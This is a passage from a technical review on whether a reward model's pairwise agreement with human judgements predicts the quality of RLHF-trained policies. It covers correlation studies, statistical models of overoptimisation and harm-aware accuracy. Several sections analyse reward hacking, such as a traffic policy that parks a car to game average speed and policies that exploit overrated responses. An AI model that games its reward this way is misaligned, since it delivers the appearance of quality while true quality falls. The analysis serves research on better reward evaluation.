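Agreement can also fall without the proxy getting any worse. If training makes the policy's responses more alike, the better response in each pair becomes harder to identify, so both the proxy and people make more mistakes.

A simple model shows why agreement alone cannot separate this from a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar responses. Suppose the true difference in quality between two responses varies with standard deviation s, the proxy's error in estimating it varies with standard deviation e, and both follow independent normal distributions centred on zero. Then:

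agreement = 1/2 + arctan(s/e) / π

When s and e are equal, agreement is 75%. It falls to 65% if the responses become twice as similar, which halves s, or if the responses stay equally varied but the proxy's errors double.

There is good evidence that unfamiliarity alone can lower accuracy. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) machine-translated human-labelled pairs of English summaries into French, Spanish and German. The reward model's accuracy was 72.3% on the originals, 70.3% when only the prompts were translated and 65.7% when only the responses were. The pairs were the same throughout, so the summaries in each pair were no closer in quality, except where translation blurred a difference. But translation is an unusual change, and the ways a policy drifts during training may lower accuracy more or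 less than translation did.

The reward model also became overconfident. With translated responses, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 14.5 to 20.0 points. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar responses from the reward model's scores, with limited success. Given one translated pair and one original, their measure identified the translated one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

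The evidence for RLHF itself is less direct. In the standard Pythia run, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold score collapsed. Close calls alone would not produce that pattern, because random mistakes between nearly equal responses would not drive average quality down. The proxy must have favoured later responses that the gold model scored lower. Close calls could also have contributed, since a policy can settle on one strange style that makes its responses both unfamiliar and alike.

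Ono and colleagues also found that SignCert-PO gave the least weight mainly to responses whose proxy scores were close to the group average, and much less often to ones with unusual internal features. This is consistent with the close-call explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the whole group had drifted away from the proxy's training data. The analysis compared each response with others from the same policy, so a shift shared by the whole group would not have made any response stand out.

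Several further measurements would help distinguish between the explanations. For each explanation, the table shows how the measurements late in training would compare with those at the start if only that explanation were true.

| Measurement | Responses are unfamiliar | Responses are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of gold scores for the same prompt | Need not change | Smaller |
| Agreement on pairs with a fixed gap in gold score | Lower | About the same |
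| Agreement between two people | About the same | Lower |
| Agreement of a new proxy trained on current responses | Well above the old proxy's | Little better than the old proxy's |
| Agreement on pairs of one starting-policy and one current response | Probably lower | Need not fall |

The fixed-gap comparison is the easiest for an experiment with a gold reward model, because it needs only scores that the experimenter already has. In the simple model, the proxy initially ranks 84% of pairs correctly when their true difference equals the original standard deviation of its error. For pairs with that same difference, the figure doesn't change if the responses merely become more alike, but it falls to 69% if the proxy's errors double in size.

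Mixed pairs, with one response from the starting policy and one from the current policy, test for the most harmful failure, in which the proxy consistently scores the new responses higher and the gold evaluator scores the old ones higher. Agreement on these pairs can then fall far below 50%. Pairs from the current policy alone might miss this failure, because a flaw that every response shares doesn't affect how the proxy ranks them.

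The right fix depends on the cause. If the responses are nearly equal in quality, each wrong choice does little harm, and further training against the same proxy may bring little more improvement. But more training can make the policy worse if the proxy scores unfamiliar responses incorrectly. The most direct remedy in that case is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses.

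## Does higher agreement predict a better policy?

Experimenters measure pairwise agreement because they expect a reward model that agrees more with people to train a better policy. To test this, researchers score many reward models against a gold evaluator, use each one to train a policy or select a policy's responses, and check whether the reward models with the highest agreement gave the best results. The correlation between agreement and results ranges from slightly below zero to about 0.9, depending on the study and which reward models it includes.

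Most studies report Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, or Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely their rankings match. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Some papers report r² instead, which makes the same result look weaker, since an r of 0.7 is an r² of 0.49.

### Ten reward models that took turns as gold

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, using the same preference data with a different share of labels reversed each time. Each one then served as the gold evaluator for the other nine, giving 90 pairings of proxy and gold model. The researchers optimised against every reward model with best-of-n and with PPO, without a KL penalty. They then measured how much of the possible improvement each proxy delivered:

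share of gain = (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

G_start is the starting policy's gold score, G_proxy is the gold score after optimising against the proxy, and G_gold is the gold score after optimising against the gold model. Scores of 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0 would give a share of 75%.

The Spearman correlation between agreement and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls the relation weak, which understates these correlations, but reward models with similar agreement still produced quite different gains. The 90 pairings also provide less evidence than 90 independent ones would, because they reuse the same ten reward models and ten policies. These reward models differed only in label noise, and agreement might predict less well for reward models that differ in architecture or training data, whose errors are probably more varied.

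The choice of test pairs also affected how well agreement predicted results. The most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one for best-of-n, but a very good response and a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the proxy has to rank mostly good responses. Agreement on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, but at only 0.15 with PPO results. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO.

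Testing reward models on pairs of the starting policy's own responses had no clear advantage. Agreement on those pairs had a correlation of 0.65 with PPO results, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for pairs from three other models, but its correlation with best-of-n results was the lowest of the four. The pairs came from the policy before PPO had changed it, so these results don't show whether agreement on the policy's responses from later in training would predict better.

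### What users preferred after training

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) judged the finished policies by human votes instead of a gold model's scores. The paper introduces PPE, the benchmark on which newer Skywork reward models outscored an older one.

The team tested nine reward models. Each scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and a randomly chosen response became the rejected one. The team then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the preferred responses without a reinforcement learning loop. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

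Frick and colleagues found that pairwise agreement with earlier Arena votes predicted these results better than any other measure of human preference they tried. They report a correlation of 0.77, or 0.80 when they scored the reward models mainly by their weakest categories of prompt. The correlation calculated from their published scores is 0.71 for agreement over all prompts.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation also depends heavily on two related reward models, Athene 70B and Athene 8B, which had the highest agreement and trained the two most popular policies. Among the other seven, it is only 0.28.

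The differences between the policies were also small. The gap between the best and worst corresponds to users preferring the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama model, but within the margin of error.

Some measures that sound similar to agreement predicted almost nothing about policy quality. One was how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 chat models, based on thousands of comparisons, matched people's ranking. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had the closest match of the nine reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest pairwise agreement, 56.6%, and produced one of the least popular policies. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a ranking of whole models, but DPO trains on the individual pairs.

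Agreement was also an imperfect predictor of policy quality. Always choosing the longer response would have reached 59.8% agreement, more than three of the nine reward models did. Yet the policy trained with OffsetBias, one of those three, was the fourth most popular.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results, but the team had picked reward models that already scored well on RewardBench. A benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones without distinguishing among the best, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that a higher RewardBench score makes a reward model worse.

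### The same reward models under best-of-n and PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest comparison. The benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven test sets covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following.

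The team also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. They measured the policy's average score on nine test sets, which was 54.1 before PPO. In the table, "matched" reward models came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on the kind of prompts that PPO used. The agreement column gives each reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes.

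| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Agreement with people | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 matched, stronger | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5% to 63.5% | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 matched, weaker | 6.1 to 41.4 | 36.2% to 62.2% | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 5 mismatched | 65.8 to 72.6 | 61.0% to 63.5% | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, agreement with people correlates at 0.89 with the PPO result. Almost all of that correlation comes from the worst reward model, which agreed with people on only 36% of pairs. The correlation falls to 0.36 without that model, and to −0.29 with all three weaker models removed. Agreement was useful for identifying a reward model that would ruin the policy, but not for choosing among the rest.

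Among the nine stronger matched reward models, how well agreement with people predicts results depends heavily on the optimiser. The correlation is 0.90 for best-of-16 and 0.12 for PPO. Best-of-16 selects from the starting policy's own responses, so a reward model that ranks ordinary responses well will usually do well. PPO can move the policy towards responses unlike those used to measure agreement.

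The PPO results may level off at about 60 for several reasons. The nine reward models differed by only four points in agreement with people, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Training the same starting policy with DPO on similar preference data gave 60.3, so 60 may be about the highest score that training on these data can reach on these test sets. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from runs with various settings, which hides any decline late in training and makes weaker reward models look better.

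The drop for mismatched reward models is easier to interpret, because two of the 17 reward models differ in little besides the model they were built from. Both trained for one pass on the same preference data at the same learning rate, and both agreed with people on 63.5% of pairs. The one built from the policy's own starting model gave a PPO result of 59.5, and the one built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave 56.4. With best-of-16, the Llama-based one did better, at 54.7 against 53.6. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap in PPO results. The team advises applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

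### How test pairs can hide a relationship

A weak correlation may be due to a poor set of test pairs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They used maths problems, where the correct answer determines which response is better, so human disagreement is not a factor.

They took 14 existing reward models and measured how far each one went wrong under best-of-n, with n up to 1,024. For each reward model they fitted one curve to the proxy reward and another to the true reward as optimisation increased, then calculated the degree of overoptimisation:

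γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-reward curve

A γ of zero means that the proxy reward tracks the true reward throughout. Reward models with a lower γ gave better results under both best-of-n and PPO, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO. Measuring γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scored responses, so the researchers looked for a test that would predict γ from fewer responses. They tried 16 designs, four of which appear below with results for one of their two policies.

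| Correct response | Incorrect responses | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| Written by a person | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 0.94 |

RewardBench's maths section uses the first design. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while the machine-written versions averaged 407. A reward model could therefore score well or badly on the human solutions because of their style. Rewriting only the correct solutions raised r² from 0.25 to 0.82, so the test itself caused much of the weakness in the relationship.

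The best scoring rule depended on the optimiser. An all-or-nothing rule, which gives credit only if every correct response outscores every incorrect one, tracked γ most closely. Ordinary pairwise agreement, the average over all pairs, predicted PPO results better. One design reached an r² above 0.83 with PPO results, while another that tracked γ at about 0.9 reached only 0.74.

Kim and colleagues take this as a reason not to design a benchmark purely to match γ, since it may then fit one optimisation method too closely. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. With 14 reward models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the two designs may predict PPO results equally well.

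### Can a less accurate reward model train a better policy?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, conclude that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 models of three sizes to answer ambiguous factual questions, with separate experiments on relevance, factuality and completeness. They got reward models of varying accuracy by saving each one at different points in its training, and they stopped PPO when KL divergence passed a set threshold. Three other reward models scored the answers, and on all three tasks the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

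The first problem is that the judges were hardly more accurate than the best proxies. Their accuracy was 69.6% against 69% on relevance, 77.8% against 77% on factuality, and 70.9% against 70% on completeness. Such a judge cannot reliably show that a policy trained with the best proxy is worse. If the judge shares errors with one of the weaker proxies, it will favour the policy that learned to exploit them.

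The reward models also differed in more than accuracy. A reward model usually gives more extreme scores the longer it trains, which affects how much PPO changes the policy. The earliest checkpoints had trained for as few as two steps, yet the lowest accuracy on factuality was already 64%. Those checkpoints were probably just predicting the more common label, so the real range of skill may have been narrow.

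Chance could also explain why the most accurate reward model doesn't produce the best policy. Suppose ten reward models train equally good policies and only noise separates the results. The most accurate reward model's policy will score highest one time in ten, and the other nine times a less accurate reward model will seem to have trained a better policy. Repeating every run with several random seeds would test this explanation.

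Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward models that produced the best policies gave feedback better suited to each task, but the reward patterns vary too much across tasks to support one mechanism. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards on relevance, less variable rewards on factuality, and rewards on completeness that were lower on average but more variable.

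Two experiments from 2026 add support to the observation that higher agreement does not always predict a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a judge model saved after 250 training steps agreed with the test labels 79.2% of the time and trained a better policy than a later, more accurate checkpoint. Judges that answered directly also trained better policies than judges that reasoned first in seven of eight comparisons, although the reasoning judges came from the training method that scored higher on the fixed test. A learned gold model rated the policies, so its biases could have contributed to these results.

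In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge scored well on a fixed test, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained the best policy. This was probably because the larger judge gave almost the same reward to every response in a group, which left the policy little to learn from, while the smaller judge's rewards varied more. The paper checked the rewards on only eight groups of four responses, but the result is consistent with the argument in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward model works for training.

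In each case the less accurate reward model also differed in another way, such as how long it had trained or how widely its scores varied, so none of these experiments shows that lower agreement is itself an advantage.

### Do specialised tests predict better?

Other papers from 2026 propose new tests and argue that these predict policy performance better than existing ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both responses are good but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. Six reward models guided a small policy, and a judge model scored its responses against those needs. Scores on the new benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised tests.

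The correlation is not strong, although the paper calls it that. If six reward models were ranked at random, a correlation of at least 0.37 would appear about a quarter of the time. The paper defends the rankings by noting that each reward model's accuracy comes from roughly 1,000 pairs per topic. That makes each accuracy score fairly precise, but the correlation is still computed from only six reward models.

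*PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported significance levels imply that the correlations were based on nine reward models, so the difference would disappear if a few of them swapped ranks. The best-of-n results also measured only how closely the selected reply resembled a counsellor's reference reply.

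*R-Align* (2026) reports a larger improvement for judge models that explain their choices. The judges' agreement with preference labels correlated only weakly with results after RLHF, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, a score that also checks the judge's explanation raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.95. A judge that picks the right response for a bad reason may well fail on new responses. But the judges' agreement with the labels on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, so it had little chance of predicting differences in the results.

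Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that weighting a reward model's errors by their likely harm to training usually improves predictions of policy quality, though the correlation can still be weak.

### Why do the answers differ?

The table lists the main results. The two PPO and DPO figures marked with an asterisk come from the papers' published scores.

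| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | Best-of-n | Share of possible gold gain | ρ = 0.75 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | PPO | Share of possible gold gain | ρ = 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes by Arena users | r = 0.71* |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven test sets | r = 0.87 |
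| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine test sets | r = 0.89*, or −0.29 without the three weakest |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | PPO | Correct maths answers | r² above 0.83 with the best test design |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Judge model with users' criteria | ρ = 0.37 |
| *PRMB* | 9 | Best-of-n | Similarity to a reference reply | ρ = 0.70 |

Much of the variation comes from the range of reward models. If r is the correlation in a varied group, and a narrower group has u times the spread in agreement, the expected correlation in the narrower group is:

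r_narrow = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.40 when the spread of agreement scores shrinks to a quarter, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Correlations will therefore be high in studies that include deliberately bad reward models and low in studies of leading ones. A developer choosing between good reward models usually faces the low correlation. Sampling error makes the choice harder still, because with 1,000 test pairs each agreement score near 75% is uncertain by about 2.7 points, almost the whole range of scores in *R-Align*.

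The optimiser and the amount of optimisation also matter. Frick and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of the starting policy's responses, so, like best-of-16, it gave the policy less opportunity than PPO does to find new responses that the reward model overrates. They caution that their results may not carry over to PPO.

Correlations also tend to be higher when the same kind of judge labels the test data and evaluates the final policy. In the Arena study, Arena users did both, so a reward model that had learned their taste in style would tend to match their labels and produce a policy they preferred. Adjusting the Arena results for style slightly lowered the correlation with human-preference agreement. The PPO results for RewardBench 2 came instead from tests of skills such as maths and coding, which agreement with human preferences measures only indirectly.

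Estimating the correlation more precisely for PPO will take a lot of compute. Each of the 17 runs for RewardBench 2 took two days on 16 GPUs. If the true correlation were 0.6, narrowing the 95% interval to 0.40–0.75 would require about 56 independent reward models, which would take about 43,000 GPU-hours at the same GPU time per run.

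## Why can equal agreement lead to different policies?

Two reward models can agree with people equally often and still train policies of different quality, as several of the correlation experiments showed. Pairwise agreement does not measure how large a reward model's errors are or which responses they favour, and both affect the quality of the policy.

### The simplest case

Suppose the proxy and gold scores of the starting policy's responses are jointly normal with correlation ρ. For a random pair of responses, let x be the difference between their gold scores, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their proxy scores, scaled the same way, is ρx + √(1 − ρ²)y, where y is standard normal noise independent of x.

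Each pair is then a point (x, y) on a plane, and the points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The gold verdict flips at the line x = 0, and the proxy's verdict flips at a second line, at an angle of arccos(ρ) to the first. The two verdicts differ only in the opposite wedges between these lines, which cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. Agreement is the rest:

A = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

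This is the earlier arctangent formula rewritten with ρ = s/√(s² + e²). Agreement rates of 60%, 70% and 80% correspond to correlations of about 0.31, 0.59 and 0.81.

On average, the response that best-of-n selects has a proxy score m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 16, m is 1.77. A response whose proxy score is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected gold score of ρz, so selection raises the gold score by ρm on average. The table gives this gain in standard deviations of the gold score:

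| Agreement | ρ | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 1.47 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

In this model, the result depends only on agreement and the amount of optimisation. A proxy with 60% agreement needs about 1,500 samples per prompt to match the result a proxy with 70% agreement achieves with 16.

The gold score rises less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the proxy score is quality plus unrelated noise, then by their formula the fraction of a rise in proxy score that reflects real improvement is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. At 70% agreement, that is about 35%.

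However, the gold score in this model keeps rising with n. Under reinforcement learning, the best policy for a given KL divergence gains ρ√(2 × KL), which also rises without a peak. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient but cannot cause overoptimisation, so real proxies must differ from the model in some way.

### Errors among the highest scores

One possible reason is that a proxy's errors are concentrated among the responses it scores highest. Compare two proxies that both agree with the gold evaluator on 90% of pairs. The first fits the normal model with ρ = 0.95. The second ranks responses perfectly, except that it places the worst 5.3% above all the others. It misranks a pair only when exactly one of the two responses belongs to that group, which is true of 10% of pairs.

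| n | Gold gain, normal errors | Gold gain, errors at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.98 | +0.47 |
| 16 | +1.68 | −0.39 |
| 100 | +2.39 | −1.7 |

With four samples, the second proxy still helps because usually none of them comes from the overrated group. With 16 samples, there is a 58% chance that at least one comes from that group, and the proxy then selects an overrated response. The gold score therefore rises and then falls as the number of samples grows, even though agreement on the starting policy's responses stays at 90%.

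The overrated responses can be ordinary rather than bad. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average. For the rest, it adds a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Average quality is 0.74 among responses that score above 1 but only 0.32 among those that score above 4, because nearly all of the higher-scoring group are ordinary responses with large positive errors.

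As the threshold rises further, average quality climbs slowly back towards 1, since ordinary responses at the top of their range need the least luck to pass. Kwa and colleagues state that it goes to 0, but their main point still holds, because average quality would rise without limit if the errors were unrelated to quality. They suggest that a dependence between errors and quality explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

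### A few enormous errors

Errors unrelated to quality can also stop optimisation from improving responses if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the responses above a high enough score threshold are on average no better than the rest, because their scores almost always reflect very large errors.

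Two proxies with the same agreement can produce very different gains in quality under best-of-n selection. For example, a proxy with normal errors and one with errors from the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, can both have 70% agreement. Best-of-16 selection improves quality by 1.04 standard deviations with the normal errors, but by only about half a standard deviation with the Cauchy errors. With best-of-100, the gains are 1.47 and about 0.1, and with best-of-1,000 the proxy with Cauchy errors produces almost no gain.

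A KL penalty gives little protection against such errors. Suppose the starting policy writes a meaningless response once in a million times, and the proxy scores it 1,000 points above average. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08, less than half that of best-of-2 sampling. With a heavy-tailed reward, there are always rarer responses with higher scores, so the average reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

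The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested do not seem to behave this way. The researchers used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts sampled from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for text with a very high reward. The best text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise average reward by less than 0.03.

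This evidence comes from two reward models of modest size. One gave ambiguous results on random text, and a search cannot cover every possible response. Still, dependent errors seem more likely than heavy tails to cause ordinary overoptimisation. Heavy tails are also easy to rule out by design, since a judge that marks responses out of 100 cannot make an error of 1,000 points. Capping a learned reward has the same effect, though it can hide real differences between very good responses.

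### A correlation that optimisation breaks

In the examples so far, the starting policy occasionally writes all of the responses that cause trouble. A proxy can also fail on responses that the starting policy rarely writes, and these have almost no effect on agreement measured before training.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. By its definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. The definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

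One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But a policy trained on average speed learns to park a car on the slip road, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind the parked car wait forever. Human drivers almost never do this, so data on normal driving would not reveal the flaw in the proxy.

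In one RLHF experiment, the proxy reward model had 70 million parameters and the gold evaluator had 8 billion. The starting policy had an average gold score of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, and training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly optimisation can go wrong. With both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy:

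gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)] / ρ

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. To calculate it, one divides each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, averages this ratio over the new policy's responses, and subtracts 1. For best-of-n, it equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

In the normal model, 70% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.59 between proxy and gold scores. If we keep that correlation but assume only that the proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 must raise the gold score by at least 0.19 standard deviations on average, whatever pattern the errors follow. For best-of-8, the lower bound is −0.07, so the average gold score could fall. Under the full normal model, the expected gains are 0.61 for best-of-4 and 0.84 for best-of-8. With a correlation of 0.81, some average improvement is guaranteed up to at least n =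 16.

The bound depends on the correlation, and estimating it from agreement with the arcsine formula is risky. For the proxy that overrated the worst 5.3% of responses, the formula converts 90% agreement into a correlation of 0.95, but the actual correlation is only about 0.5 if that proxy's scores are normally distributed. An experimenter who has gold scores should therefore calculate the correlation directly.

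The bound is also a reason to penalise χ² instead of KL divergence, because χ² grows much faster when the policy favours responses that were once very rare. In the RLHF experiment, the gold score was 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. The two penalties differed more clearly in reliability. Under a separate judge, the five policies trained with the χ² penalty won 52% to 54% of comparisons against the starting policy, while one of the five trained with the KL penalty won only 12%.

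### Correct rankings with small score differences

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still work poorly for reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy writes two responses equally often. Agreement is 100% whether the better one scores 1 point higher or 0.02 points higher, but each update pushes the policy towards it 50 times as strongly with the larger gap.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* relates training time to reward variance, the variance of the proxy's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by 10. The result applies to the gold score as well as the proxy reward, however accurate the proxy is.

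To test this, the researchers trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A larger reward model supplied all the labels and served as the gold evaluator. They also built a sixth proxy by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale, so their variances are comparable.

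| Proxy | Reward variance | Agreement on the policy's responses | Agreement on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed proxy raised the gold score of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. During the first two passes through the prompts, one of the trained proxies raised the gold score faster than the gold model did. That advantage was temporary because the score levelled off sooner under the proxies, and it can fall if training continues.

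Across the six proxies, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold score after one pass, while agreement on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28. A simple average of variance and agreement did best, at 0.94. With only six proxies, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.1 to almost 1. The five trained proxies cannot separate the two explanations, because their variance and their agreement on the policy's responses fall together down the table. Only the artificial sixth proxy separates them. It shows that perfect agreement is not enough, but not how often low variance holds back real reward models.

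In a second experiment with four public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise as much. Which of the four was best also depended on the starting policy, because the same reward model can separate one policy's responses clearly and give another's nearly equal scores.

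Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't solve the problem, because it also amplifies the random noise in each update. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a proxy that ranks every response correctly is always the best possible one for that method.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues extend this argument by analyzing how each kind of error affects the policy during training. Their analysis depends on how quickly training raises a response's probability. In their simplest setting, this rate is the response's current probability multiplied by its advantage, so a common response with a small advantage can gain probability faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

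Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The growth rate is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, about 17 times as high. The policy comes to produce mostly the mediocre response, and the best response becomes so rare that training may take an extremely long time to find it again.

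Now suppose that the proxy mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.98, the mediocre response has a slightly negative advantage, and the best response is the only one that grows. The mistake has helped. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their full classification is as follows:

| Error in the proxy | Effect | Reason |
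|---|---|---|
| High score for a poor response | Harmful | Training promotes it, which is reward hacking |
| Middling score for a poor but common response | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Usually benign | Training makes the response rarer anyway |
| Wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes | Benign | It hardly affects the updates |
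| Low score for a mediocre but common response | Beneficial | The policy moves on to better responses |

The classification in the fourth row describes early training better than late training. The proof covers a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the response must be for the error to stay benign. Rare, overrated responses also cause the overoptimisation in the examples above.

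The stalling effect also appears in real training. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at first, giving half credit for each sometimes led the policy to learn only the easy one. In those cases, it learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. With other pairs of constraints, half credit worked well.

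### Harm-aware accuracy

This classification leads to a modified version of agreement. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the average proxy score of the policy's own responses to that prompt. A pair therefore counts as correct when:

r(rejected) < max[r(preferred), policy's average score]

If the policy's average proxy score is 2.0 and the proxy scores the preferred response 0.5 and the rejected one 1.2, the pair counts as correct because training would discourage both responses. If the scores are instead 1.5 and 2.6, the pair counts as an error because training would promote the rejected response. Calculating the average takes some extra samples from the policy but no extra gold verdicts.

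Shang and colleagues compared ordinary agreement with harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. A separate reward model provided the gold scores. Harm-aware accuracy usually had the higher rank correlation with the rise in gold score. Choosing the reward model with the best harm-aware accuracy also usually gave up less of the achievable improvement than choosing by ordinary agreement.

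The improvement was still modest, with all the correlations below 0.4 and some negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Giving less weight to pairs of improbable responses did not help consistently. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much weaker predictor of the results than accuracy on the training prompts.

The rule behind harm-aware accuracy may have a weakness. If the proxy gives an excellent response a very low score, the measure does not count the mistake as long as the rejected response is also below average, even though training would then suppress the response that the experimenter most wants. Like ordinary agreement, the measure also does not account for the size of errors.

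### How the KL penalty magnifies errors

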